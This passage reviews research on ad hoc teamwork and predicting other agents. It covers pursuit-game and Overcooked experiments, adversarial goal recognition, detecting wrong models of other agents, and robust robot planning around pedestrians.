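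*Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain* (Barrett, Stone and Kraus, 2011) measured the loss in a game where four predators have to surround one prey. The opposite edges of the grid are joined, so the predators can't trap the prey against a wall and must block all four sides. The prey moves at random. Three of the predators follow fixed programs, and the fourth, which is in A's position, has to cooperate with them without communicating. This is ad hoc teamwork, or cooperation with teammates whose behaviour nobody agreed in advance.

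Greedy predators go to the nearest free cell beside the prey and mostly ignore one another. Teammate-aware predators divide the cells beside the prey among themselves, and the predator with the farthest to go chooses first. A predator already beside the prey may give up its cell to one farther away.

The planning predator used either value iteration or tree search. Value iteration works out the best action in every possible position, which took about 12 hours on a computing cluster for a five-by-five grid. Tree search samples possible futures from the current position and took less than a minute per game. The table shows the average number of steps to a capture on that grid, over 1,000 runs per condition. The starting positions and random events were the same for every method.

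| What the fourth predator does | Greedy teammates, right model | Teammate-aware teammates, right model | Teammate-aware teammates, greedy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the behaviour in its model | 7.74 | 7.41 | 13.75 |
| Plans by value iteration | 5.19 | 5.66 | 9.92 |
| Plans by tree search | 5.50 | 5.92 | 9.97 |

(The paper also gives 5.92 for value iteration in one place, but 5.66 appears twice and 5.92 is the result for tree search, so 5.92 is probably a slip.)

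With the wrong model, the planners took 68 to 75 per cent longer than with the right one. They also took longer than the 7.41 steps needed by a predator that behaved like its teammates. Better planning did little to make up for the bad prediction. Value iteration finds the best possible plan for a given model, but with the wrong model it was only 0.05 steps faster than tree search.

The loss probably occurs because the two kinds of teammate choose their cells differently. A planner that expects a greedy teammate to take the nearest free cell will head for a different one, which a teammate-aware predator may already have chosen. The opposite mismatch also hurts the team, because a predator that behaves in the teammate-aware way relies on the others to move aside, and greedy ones won't.

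### Why errors cost less with random teammates

Barrett and colleagues repeated the test with two kinds of teammate that choose their moves partly at random. One heads for the nearest free cell beside the prey but sometimes takes a longer route. The other picks a new destination near the prey at every step and gradually closes in. The planner did not do much worse when it mistook one kind for the other.

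The researchers suggest two reasons. The two kinds of random teammate often make the same moves, and a plan for random teammates already has to cope with surprises. Two example positions illustrate the first reason. In one, the two predictable predators, greedy and teammate-aware, make different moves, so the total variation distance between their moves is 1, the maximum. The distance between the two random predators is only 0.28, because one chooses between two moves with probabilities 0.879 and 0.119, and the other with probabilities 0.596 and 0.388. In the second position, the predictable pair again differ completely, while the random pair make the same move.

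The second reason is the effect on A's plan. If A gives a move by B a probability of 0.12, the plan includes a response to it, but if A is certain that B won't make the move, the plan may depend on B being somewhere else.

When the planner knew only that its teammates were one of the four kinds, it usually worked out which kind in time. On a 20-by-20 grid, with the predators that keep choosing new destinations as teammates, it needed 27.83 steps, compared with 26.14 when it knew their kind from the start. Copying their behaviour took 173.46 steps.

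### Teammates that fit none of the models

A harder test used predators written by computer science students, who did not know their programs would be used this way. Barrett and colleagues kept the 12 of 41 programs that caught the prey within 15 steps on average on the small grid. The planner still had only its four models, all of them wrong for these predators. It assigned each model a probability, updated the probabilities after every move, and planned with the models weighted accordingly.

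On the 20-by-20 grid, teams with this planner caught the prey in 26.47 steps, compared with 37.83 when the fourth predator ran the same student program as the other three. A fourth predator that followed any one of the four known behaviours throughout did much worse than one running the student's program. The mixture helped because the planner only needed a model that predicted the next few moves fairly well, and it could rely on a different model later in the chase.

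Imitation was also easier to beat than it sounds, because a copy of a teammate repeats that teammate's weaknesses instead of compensating for them. For example, one student's predators each blocked the prey only from a side fixed in advance, even if that meant a long walk. The advantage of planning also depended on the size of the grid. It was very small on the five-by-five grid, where the mixture needed 10.26 steps and the student programs needed 10.40.

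The researchers then let the planner learn a fifth model during the chase, a decision tree that predicts a move using simple questions about the agents' positions. By the end of an average chase, the tree had only about 27 examples to learn from, but adding it still cut the average chase from 10.26 steps to 7.98. At the last step of each chase, the planner gave the learned model an average weight of 0.67, although the model was right only 26% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five possible actions.

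Barrett and colleagues think the learned model helped by making the planner consider moves that the other four models ruled out. A planner that expects a teammate to step aside can wait behind it indefinitely. If it also considers that the teammate might stay put, it has a reason to walk round. A model's average accuracy doesn't show this benefit.

A follow-up study, *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2016), supports the result with 29 more student teams from a later course, for a total of 41. The researchers counted how many times the predators caught the prey in 500 steps. With the new teams on the 20-by-20 grid, a planner with the same four wrong models made 13.36 captures, compared with 9.97 for a predator that matched its teammates. The models' predictions of the students' moves scored 0.098 on a scale where 0 is a uniform guess and 1 is perfect knowledge.

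When the planner had watched 28 of the 29 teams for 50,000 steps each and then met the remaining one, its knowledge score was 0.280 and it caught the prey more often than with the four wrong models. It did better still when it knew exactly how its teammates behaved. The four wrong models were therefore good enough for the planner to beat imitation, but it caught the prey less often than it could have with better ones.

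### Mistaking the goal and mistaking the style

Later work suggests that a planner loses more by being wrong about what its teammates are trying to do than about how they do it. In *Making Friends in the Dark*, Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023) tested a policy-mixing agent like the one in their 2022 paper. In their version of the pursuit game, two agents have to stand on particular sides of the prey, and the planning agent sees only the cells around it. A capture earns 100 points, and each step before the capture subtracts one.

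In one test, the agent did not know whether its teammate was greedy or teammate-aware. In another, it did not know which of four pairs of cells it and its teammate had to occupy. The table compares an agent that knew the answer, one that inferred it, and one that picked a possibility at random at each step and followed the policy for it.

| What is uncertain | Knows the answer | Infers it | Chooses at random |
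|---|---|---|---|
| The teammate's style | 86.97 | 86.41 | 81.34 |
| The cells to occupy | 88.03 | 82.59 | 47.59 |

Choosing at random lowered the score by about five points when only the teammate's style was uncertain and by about 35 when the goal was uncertain. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the random choice was right half the time in the first test and a quarter of the time in the second. The scores also varied a lot over the 32 trials. In two of the team's mazes, choosing at random among possible destinations did not measurably lower the score, so uncertainty about the goal matters only if the different goals require different actions.

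*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on larger grids, with up to 970,200 states. The agent sees only a five-by-five area, and a neural network infers from the agent's observations which known team it has joined and which known task the team is doing. The tasks differ in which side each team member has to approach a target from. One of the teams always goes for the closest target.

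The researchers scored each result on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the teammate that the agent replaced, and counted 0.9 or more as near-optimal. One version of their program was near-optimal in 10 of 12 conditions and the other in 11. But the random policy is so slow that large delays lower the score only slightly. In one condition on a ten-by-ten grid, the better version took 59.38 steps to catch the prey when it had to infer the task, compared with 16.27 for an agent that knew it, yet it scored 0.89, just below the threshold. When it had to infer the team, it took 18.77 steps, compared with 20.17 for an agent that knew the team, so not knowing the team did not slow it down.

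The network recognised tasks sooner than teams, so slower recognition does not explain the larger loss for tasks. A few steps of confusion about the task are probably enough to send two agents to the same side of the prey. The program had trained with all the teams and tasks in this test, so the results don't show how large the loss would be with an unfamiliar team.

In robot soccer, the teammates' style made little difference. In the follow-up by Barrett and colleagues, an agent joined one of seven existing teams, six of them from the 2013 RoboCup competition, and attacked a goal with one teammate against two defenders. A single policy learned from all seven teams together scored in 38.2 per cent of attacks. A program with a separate policy for each team, which found the right one by trial and error, reached 41.8 per cent after about 10,000 attacks. With three teammates against five defenders,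 the single policy scored in 35.0 per cent of attacks, and the program with separate policies reached 35.7 per cent after about 20,000 attacks.

According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), research on ad hoc teamwork has mostly varied teammates' style and kept everything else about them the same. Many published tests may therefore underestimate how much a wrong prediction harms the plan.

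### Overcooked and unfamiliar partners

In the cooking game Overcooked, players make and serve soup in a cramped kitchen. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained only with copies of themselves did well together but much worse with people. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with people. A natural explanation is that the agents trained with copies predicted their human partners wrongly, because they had in effect learned to expect a partner that acts as they would.

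The more recent *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) points to a simpler cause, which is that such agents have not trained on the positions an unknown partner might create. Adding those positions to their training removed much of the difficulty of playing with unfamiliar partners. An agent that has only played with its own copy may never have seen an onion left on the wrong counter, or learned what to do about it. It can respond poorly even if it predicts its partner's next move perfectly. The loss then comes from the planning agent's own policy, and a better model of the partner would not remove it.

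Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game is a poor test of coordination with strangers. They built a new version in which having practised every position is not enough and some tasks require the players to work out a shared convention as they play.

Telling an agent more about its partner does not always help either. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes a test in which transformers, the kind of network used in language models, received their teammates' actions as an additional input. This gave them the information they needed to adapt, but they did not learn to use it. Across six layouts and four families of rule-following teammates, the transformers' scores did not rise steadily with more episodes.

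In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), a coding agent writes the policy for the new version of Overcooked as an ordinary program. In some runs, the agent was told to maximise only the score the program earned when playing with a copy of itself. The paper still presents such agents as able to coordinate with partners they have never met. If they can, optimising a policy for play with its own copies need not produce habits that unfamiliar partners can't follow, and the 2019 failures were due in large part to how those agents learned.

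### Opponents that feign a goal

A teammate may be hard to predict, but unlike an opponent, it has no reason to make A's predictions fail. If B is an opponent and A's plan depends on B's first step, B can choose that step for its effect on A.

Suppose B benefits if A arrives late in the two-passage corridor. A watches one move and then enters a passage. B wants the pear but first steps left, towards the apple. A concludes that B wants the apple, so A enters the passage to the pear. B turns round and takes the pear, and A has to walk the length of the corridor to fetch the apple. The feint adds two steps to B's route. A needs 17 steps, compared with nine if B had walked straight to the pear. If A had picked a passage at random without watching, it would have needed 12 steps on average, five fewer than it needed after the wrong prediction.

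A can't solve this by always assuming the opposite of what it sees, because B could then go straight to its goal. If B feints half the time, A learns nothing from B's first step and might as well set off at once. A then loses the saving of 2.2 steps that it could get by watching an indifferent B at even odds.

In *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, Ang, Chan and colleagues study an attacker that knows a defender is watching. In their example, the attacker starts on a small grid with three possible targets. If it always took a shortest path, a step to the left would show that it wants the target on that side. The other two targets lie in the same direction as each other, and the attacker can reach the nearer one by a shortest path without showing which of the two it wants. Pretending to want the target on the left would take extra steps.

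Ang and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. At each step, the attacker moves and the defender chooses a target to protect. The defender scores whenever it protects the attacker's real target, and it may also gain from every step the attacker takes. The attacker has to balance the length of its path against how much the path reveals about its target. The defender's best strategy is usually to choose targets at random with specific probabilities, which leaves the attacker no mistaken belief to exploit. To simplify the computation of such strategies, the researchers assume that the defender considers only the attacker's present position and not its earlier path. They don't test how much a defender would lose by relying on ordinary goal inference.

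The worst case also matters more against an opponent. With a teammate, A's errors matter only as often as the situations that cause them happen to arise, but an opponent that understands A's model can create those situations. This is why the cautious soccer program that Albrecht and colleagues describe was worth having against an optimal opponent, even though it won less often against a weaker one.

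### Which errors matter most

An error costs nothing unless it changes A's reply, and this is also true of errors about B's desires.

When a wrong prediction does change A's reply, the harm depends on whether A can still correct it. A can't see B from inside the passages, so choosing the wrong one adds eight steps, whereas turning back after one step would add only two. Once A has committed to a passage, mispredicting B's later moves does no harm. Over five moves, a predictor that gets only B's first move wrong can therefore be much worse for A than one that gets only the first move right. In Zhu and Lin's crowded grids, a collision was the irreversible step because it gave the planner the worst possible score for that run.

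Small errors can also add up to a large loss if they recur. With a γ of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1, the formula's limit on the loss is 18 if A can make the error at every step, but 1.8 if A makes it only once, at the first step.

*Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2025) describes a simulated household where an agent and a simulated human prepare meals and tidy up without talking to each other. When the agent did not predict the human's actions, the two kept reaching for the same things, first a cupcake, then a chocolate bar, then the cutlets. Each clash wasted little time, but the whole routine took 34 steps instead of 28. Over 100 routines, the team needed about 1.1 times as many steps without the predictions. The simulated human was a program with fixed preferences, whereas a real person might have noticed the clashes and adjusted.

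Adding predictors does not solve the problem if they all make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested language models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about its teammates 86.9 per cent of the time when it had evidence about them. Three independent observers with that accuracy would all be wrong only about once in 445 cases. But three copies of the model were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent observers, because they tended to be wrong about the same teammates.

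## Detecting a wrong model and limiting the damage

Suppose B wants neither fruit and is pacing between cells 3 and 4 while it waits for someone. A considers only two hypotheses, that B wants the apple and that B wants the pear. If A starts with equal priors and a β of 1.10, its probability for the pear alternates between 0.9 and 0.5 while B paces. A cannot tell from these probabilities that both hypotheses are wrong.

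A can find signs of a wrong model in the likelihoods before it rescales them. An agent that wanted one of the fruits would pace for ten steps with a probability of about 0.000006. An agent that moved at random would do so with a probability of about 0.001, which is 165 times as high. Rescaling hides this poor fit because it only compares the candidates with one another. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) points out that an observer can come to believe an agent is of a certain type when it is not. The observer also can't rule out that type completely if the type gives every observed action some probability, as the noisy-rational model does.

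Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, tested what happens when the true goal is missing from the list of possible goals. A simulated robot drove past an obstacle towards one of two goals. The researchers removed that goal from the list, leaving the other goal and two places well away from the robot's path. The table shows how confident four programs were in their top choice, which was always wrong, at the end of 200 trips.

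| Program | Average probability of the top choice | Trips with a probability of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| WoRD | 0.80 | 3% |
| Particle filter (many weighted guesses) | 0.82 | 38% |
| Simple baseline | 0.98 | 95% |
| Kalman filters (one bell-shaped estimate per goal) | 1.00 | 100% |

For each candidate goal, WoRD generates paths that fit both the observed movement and the way agents moved in its training data, then scores the goal by how closely these paths match the observations. This kept it from being nearly certain of a wrong goal, but it still gave its top choice an average probability of 0.80. That is far too high, because a program with no useful evidence should give each of the three candidates a probability of one third. WoRD did better when the true goal was on the list and Anschel and Keren added six irrelevant ones. Its accuracy fell from 93 to 75 per cent, but the average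 probability of its top choice also fell, from 0.91 to 0.60, which would have given a planner some warning.

### Loops that raise confidence

A goal recognition method can become more confident as the observed behaviour makes less sense. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) describes an agent on an 11-by-11 grid with three possible goals. The agent takes a shortest path towards the first goal as far as a certain cell, then repeatedly walks in a loop back to that cell. The cost-difference method of Ramírez and Geffner gave the first goal a probability of 0.9693 when the agent first reached the cell and 0.9842 when it came back.

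The corridor shows why. The method gives each goal a score of 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), where Δ is the extra cost of a plan that includes the observed moves, compared here with the lowest-cost plan of any kind. When B first steps to cell 4, Δ is zero for the pear and two for the apple. With β set to 1, the scores are 0.5 and 0.119, which gives the pear a probability of 0.81. If B steps back to cell 3 and returns, Δ rises to two for the pear and four for the apple. The scores fall to 0.119 and 0.018, but the pear's probability rises to 0.87. The 1 in the denominator lowers a goal's score most when Δ is small, so it reduces the leading goal's score the most. As B wastes more steps, the 1 matters less and the leading goal's probability rises. Masters and Sardina prove that this probability rises whenever the agent wastes the same amount of effort with respect to every goal, however little.

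Replacing the score with e^(−βΔ) stops the rise, but the probability then stays at 0.9842 however many loops the agent makes. To bring it down, Masters and Sardina measure how efficient the agent has been:

$$\mathrm{RM}(O) = \max_g \frac{c(g)}{c(g,O)}$$

Here *c*(*g*) is the cost of the cheapest plan for goal *g*, and *c*(*g*, *O*) is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed moves *O*. This "rationality measure" is 1 if the agent has been perfectly efficient with respect to at least one goal, and falls towards zero as it wastes effort with respect to all of them. The measure then sets β:

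$$P(g \mid O) \propto e^{-\beta\,\Delta(g,O)}, \qquad \beta = \mathrm{RM}(O)^{\gamma}$$

The constant γ (not the discount rate here) determines how quickly confidence falls. In the corridor, with γ = 2, the pear's probability is 0.88 when B first reaches cell 4, 0.74 after one loop and 0.65 after two. The next table shows the probability of the leading goal in the grid example.

| Visit to the cell | Cost difference, β = 1 | Cost difference, β = 0.1 | New formula, γ = 2 |
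|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.969 | 0.420 | 0.984 |
| Second | 0.984 | 0.466 | 0.575 |
| Third | 0.984 | 0.479 | 0.430 |
| Tenth | 0.984 | 0.482 | 0.338 |

By the tenth visit, the new formula gives the three goals almost equal probabilities. A fixed low β doesn't achieve this, because it makes the method slower to become confident when the agent is walking efficiently and still lets confidence rise with every loop.

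In a second example, the agent zigzags across the grid. With a β of 1, the old method gave the third goal a probability of 0.98, later gave the first goal 0.995, and then gave the third goal 0.61. At the same three points, the new formula gave those goals 0.63, 0.60 and 0.36. The two methods always rank the goals in the same order, so the new formula helps only a planner that uses the probabilities and not just the top choice.

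Confidence also recovers slowly, because the measure covers the whole path. If B stops pacing after its tenth visit to cell 4 and walks straight to cell 7, next to the pear, the formula gives the pear a probability of only 0.59. Masters and Sardina leave how to restore confidence to future work. The measure also gives no warning if B walks efficiently to an unlisted goal that lies on the way to a listed one. For example, if B wants to sit on a bench in cell 7, its behavior looks perfectly rational for an agent seeking the pear until it sits down.

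### Estimating beta during the interaction

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, also adjust β, but they infer it from each move using Bayes' rule. They interpret it as a measure of how well the model is currently predicting a person, whether or not the person is rational:

$$b'(\beta) \propto P(a \mid s, g, \beta)\; b(\beta)$$

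Here *b* is the probability of each value of β before the move, and *b*′ is the probability after. Suppose A assumes that B wants the pear and considers β equally likely to be 1.10 or 0. After B has paced for six steps, A gives β = 0 a probability of about 0.96. A then predicts a step to the right with probability 0.52. If β were fixed at 1.10, that probability would still be 0.9.

Fisac and colleagues use about ten values of β. Between moves, they move the probabilities of these values back towards equality, so old moves count for less and confidence can recover. A planner can estimate β and the person's goal together. When β is low, the forecast spreads over more places. The planner rejects any point on its path where the predicted probability of a collision is above 1 per cent, so a wider forecast makes the robot keep farther away from the person.

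They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with a small drone. The drone either estimated β or used a fixed value of 0.05 (low confidence) or 10 (high confidence). When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three versions did about equally well. In the second setting, people had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The drone that estimated β usually kept farther from them than the other two, and it reached its destination sooner. In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one. All three versions kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

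These conditions were favourable in some respects, because the drone encountered only one person at a time and the person's replayed movements couldn't change in response to it. The planner also judges a path by its single most dangerous moment, which can understate the risk of the whole path. Fisac and colleagues rely on frequent replanning to correct this.

A low β also represents only one kind of ignorance. It describes an agent that wanders, but an agent with a goal missing from the planner's list may walk fast in a straight line. On an open grid with four possible moves, a random walker has about a 0.1 per cent chance of taking five consecutive steps in a given direction. A planner that ignores anything less likely than 1 per cent would therefore leave that path out of its forecast, even though an agent with an unlisted goal in that direction would take it.

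### Adding a hypothesis of random behaviour

A can instead add a "none of these" hypothesis to its list of goals, which treats B's movement as random and is equivalent to including a β of 0. If the prior for this hypothesis is 0.1 and B paces for eight steps, the hypothesis's probability rises to 0.87. It doesn't usefully predict what B will do next, but A can infer from its high probability that the other hypotheses are unreliable.

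How quickly A corrects a wrong model depends heavily on its prior. Suppose A begins 90 per cent sure that B is moving at random, and B walks steadily towards a pear that A knows about. Each step multiplies the odds against randomness by only 1.8, so A needs eight steps to become 90 per cent sure that B is walking to the pear, but B reaches it in five.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) calculates this delay for a robot near a pedestrian. The person either walks nearly straight ahead or moves in random directions, and the robot starts with a 90 per cent probability on random movement. If the person does walk nearly straight, the robot takes between 3.2 seconds, when they walk exactly as expected, and 11.2 seconds, when they keep 15 degrees off that course, to raise the probability of straight walking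 to 90 per cent. Fifteen degrees is the largest deviation that the researchers still count as likely for such a walker. To be safe, the robot has to guard against both possibilities for the full 11.2 seconds.

### Testing a model without a rival

A can also test a model without comparing it with another hypothesis, by checking whether the observed path is unusual compared with the paths the model would typically produce. The path's low probability isn't enough to show this, because every long path is improbable.

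Suppose the corridor is too long for B to reach a fruit during the test. According to A's model, each of B's steps goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. If B paces, half its steps go the wrong way, whichever fruit it wants. Under the model, the probability of at least two wrong steps out of four is 0.05, at least three out of six is 0.016, and at least four out of eight is 0.005. If A rejects a hypothesis when this probability falls below 0.01, it rejects both after eight steps.

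Counting mistakes works here because the chance of a mistake is always the same. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, present a test for models whose predictions change from step to step:

1. After each real action, the program draws actions from the model's prediction for the same moment. Over time, this builds up a set of imaginary records (usually 50) that the model could have produced, and one more as a reference.
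2. It scores the real record and the imaginary ones by how well they fit the model's predictions. One score, for instance, divides the probability of each action taken by that of the most likely action, and averages the results.
3. It calculates how far each imaginary record's score is from the reference, and fits a bell curve, which may be lopsided, to these differences.
4. It finds where the real record falls on the curve. If the curve's height there is less than 1 per cent of its peak, the program rejects the model.

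The first test used agents that chose among 2, 10 or 20 actions with probabilities that changed randomly at each step. The model was correct in half of the 1,000 interactions. With most combinations of scores, the program made the right decision at nearly every time step, and each update took less than ten milliseconds. A score based only on how often the agent chose each action overall did very badly, because over a long period any two of these agents choose every action about equally often.

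The results were worse with agents that responded to the other player's moves in simple two-player games. The test usually accepted correct models, but it often failed to reject wrong ones. A wrong model may differ from the agent only in how it responds to moves that the other player never makes. When the other player chose its moves at random, it saw more of the agent's responses, and the test became considerably more accurate, especially for agents based on decision trees. Accuracy was still fairly low for agents based on neural networks, some of which behaved almost identically. A player that moves at random also gives up what it could have earned with better moves.

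Failing to reject a nearly correct model counts as an error in these tests, but it would hardly matter to a planner. A bigger problem in practice may be that, given enough data, a test can reject a model whose small inaccuracies never change the planner's decisions. A also can't tell from a rejection which part of the model is wrong. B may have an unlisted goal, or it may want the pear and be much more careless than A assumed.

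### Switching models or learning new ones

Once A has rejected a model, it needs a replacement. Albrecht and Stone's survey lists questioning and revising models without human help as an open problem. *Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2023) describes a program that does some of this during a game. The program has several models of each other player, made of small decision trees, and every model starts with a score of 100. When a model mispredicts a move, the program subtracts a penalty that depends mostly on how far the predicted position was from the real one. An error in the direction the player faces counts a tenth as much. The program uses the model with the highest score and can adjust that model during play. If no model fits well over several steps, the program learns a new one.

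One test was Fort Attack, a game in which three guards defend a fort against three attackers. The program controlled one guard and had learned its models from 10,000 examples of simple hand-written strategies. The table shows how often the guards won over 150 games.

| What the program did | Others used the simple strategies | Others used unfamiliar strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its original models | 63% | 47% |
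| Switched, with the same penalty for every error | 68% | 45% |
| Switched, with larger penalties for larger errors | 73% | 55% |

Switching with equal penalties didn't help against unfamiliar strategies. No model can be exactly right about these, so knowing which one is nearly right is more useful. With 150 games, however, chance could explain a difference of eight percentage points. The version in the first row neither switched models nor revised them, so the results don't separate the effects of switching and revising.

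Fairly inaccurate models can still be useful. In simulated robot soccer, one program's models correctly predicted between 66 and 86 per cent of the other players' actions. In games with two attackers and two defenders, its team scored in 79 per cent of attacks with these predictions and 67 per cent without them. With four attackers and five defenders, it scored in 30 per cent with predictions and 26 per cent without.

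A planner with suitable examples can also learn an agent's inefficient habits in advance, as *GRAIL* does. In a gridworld with inefficient agents and six possible goals, the three versions of GRAIL had accuracies of 0.42 to 0.47 when only 10 per cent of each path was visible, compared with 0.31 for a method that learns by trial and error. This lead is uncertain because the results varied so much between runs. With four goals and 30 per cent of the path visible, one version identified the goal every time.

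### Keeping options open

Learning a better model takes time, and A may have to act before it has one. If a delay would do little harm, A can watch B for longer, as in the version of the corridor with two walled passages. A can also make moves that suit several hypotheses. Suppose a third passage, between the other two, leads to cell 4 in eight steps. From there A can see which fruit B has left and reach it in four more. This route always takes 12 steps, while a direct passage takes eight if A is right about B's goal and 16 if it is wrong. If A is equally likely to be right or wrong, both routes take 12 steps on average. If A is right with probability 0.9, a direct passage takes 8.8 steps on average, so the middle passage is 3.2 steps longer.

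*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023) turns this idea into a planning method. It assumes that the other agent's intent will become clear at a certain "branching time". Until then, the robot follows a single path. After that, the plan splits into one branch for each possible intent, and each branch takes into account how the other agent would respond. This is less cautious than assuming that the uncertainty will last for the whole plan, but less rash than committing to the most likely intent at once.

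In *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025), the planner minimises the average cost over all intents, but its path must satisfy constraints such as collision avoidance under every intent. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) shows how to adapt a faster planning method to the same kind of problem.

These plans depend on the right branching time. If the other agent's intent is still unclear by then, the robot has counted on information it doesn't have, which is a milder form of the QMDP planner's mistake. The plan also needs a branch for the agent's real intent. If it has branches only for going to the apple and going to the pear, the robot has no plan for an agent that paces.

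### Planning for the worst case

A more cautious planner considers a set *M* of models and picks the action whose worst result is best:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \;\min_{m \in M}\; V_m(a)$$

*V*_m(*a*) is the value of action *a* if model *m* is right. This "maximin" rule doesn't use the probabilities of the models, so A doesn't need to trust its posterior. In the example with three passages, the rule always picks the middle one, because its 12 steps are better than the 16 that a direct passage might take. It does so even if A is 99 per cent sure of B's goal and a direct passage would take only 8.08 steps on average.

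A can reduce this drawback by leaving unlikely possibilities out of the set. Bansal and colleagues' planner does this with a person's actions. It calculates each action's probability from its current beliefs, discards actions below a threshold and treats the rest as equally possible. It then finds every place the person could reach through such actions, accounting for how its beliefs would change as the person moves, and keeps the robot out of all of them.

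One test of the new planner used a person whose real goal lay midway between the two goals in the robot's model. An ordinary Bayesian forecast gave a high probability to the person turning towards one of the two goals and too little to the space between them, so the robot collided with the person in a simulation. The new planner treated walking straight ahead as likely enough to consider, and the robot passed safely. It also left the robot more room to move than a forecast that included everywhere the person could physically go. If the threshold for considering an action is too high, however, the planner discards actions that the person may really take. The evidence is limited to a few demonstrations, with no collision rate over many trials.

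*Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, by Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, describes a planner that assumes people will cooperate in avoiding collisions and searches about four seconds ahead. Before adding a move to the plan, it checks whether a pedestrian could cause a collision by changing speed within a set limit. If so, it discards the move. It does not check for worst cases that would only cause a delay.

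In one simulation, a robot crossed paths with three pedestrians. Some pedestrians cooperated, some pushed ahead, and others were overcautious. One planner always planned for the worst, and the rest assumed that all the pedestrians would cooperate. The table shows the results of 20 trials.

| Planner | Average delay | Trials in which it planned to slow down from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the worst at all times | 4.95 s | 100% |
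| Expects cooperation, with an emergency check | 3.35 s | 30% |
| Expects the worst only where a collision is possible | 3.22 s | 85% |

None of these planners collided, and all had to slow down in every trial. Without the emergency check, the planner that expected cooperation would have collided in 70 per cent of trials. The selective planner reduced the delay by 35 per cent compared with the planner that was always pessimistic. It was hardly faster than the planner with the emergency check, but it predicted far more of its slowdowns, which should make its movements smoother.

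Wrong predictions still delayed the robot, even when it stayed safe. In 100 trials with a single pedestrian, the selective planner lost an average of 0.66 seconds when the pedestrian was cooperative, as it had predicted, 1.09 seconds when the pedestrian was overcautious and 1.60 seconds when the pedestrian pushed ahead. The approach also assumes that nobody is trying to obstruct the robot. An opponent could exploit the planner because it prepares for the worst only at the last moment.

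### Robots that freeze

Caution can stop a robot altogether. *Frozone* (2020) describes the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot's collision-avoidance system finds that every possible velocity could lead to a collision, so the robot halts or moves back and forth indefinitely. A planner that is uncertain about its model of each pedestrian can contribute to this by allowing for so many possible paths that the combined forecasts cover all the free space in a crowd.

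A robot's performance can drop before the robot stops moving. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which a robot performed three times worse at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not actually freeze until the density reached 0.55. The paper counts an autonomous car that creeps across a junction as a form of the same problem.

*Frozone* partly addresses this problem by having the robot predict which pedestrians might box it in, mark out the zone where this could happen, and steer away from it early. This means taking a detour, and the method is meant for crowds of up to about one person per square metre.

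*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports earlier arguments that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone is going, unless it also models how people and robots cooperate. In a dense crowd there may be no gap until someone makes room, so a robot that treats people's paths as fixed may find no way through. A robot that expects people to make room can keep moving, but the collisions that Lo and colleagues predicted show that it needs a safeguard for when people don't.
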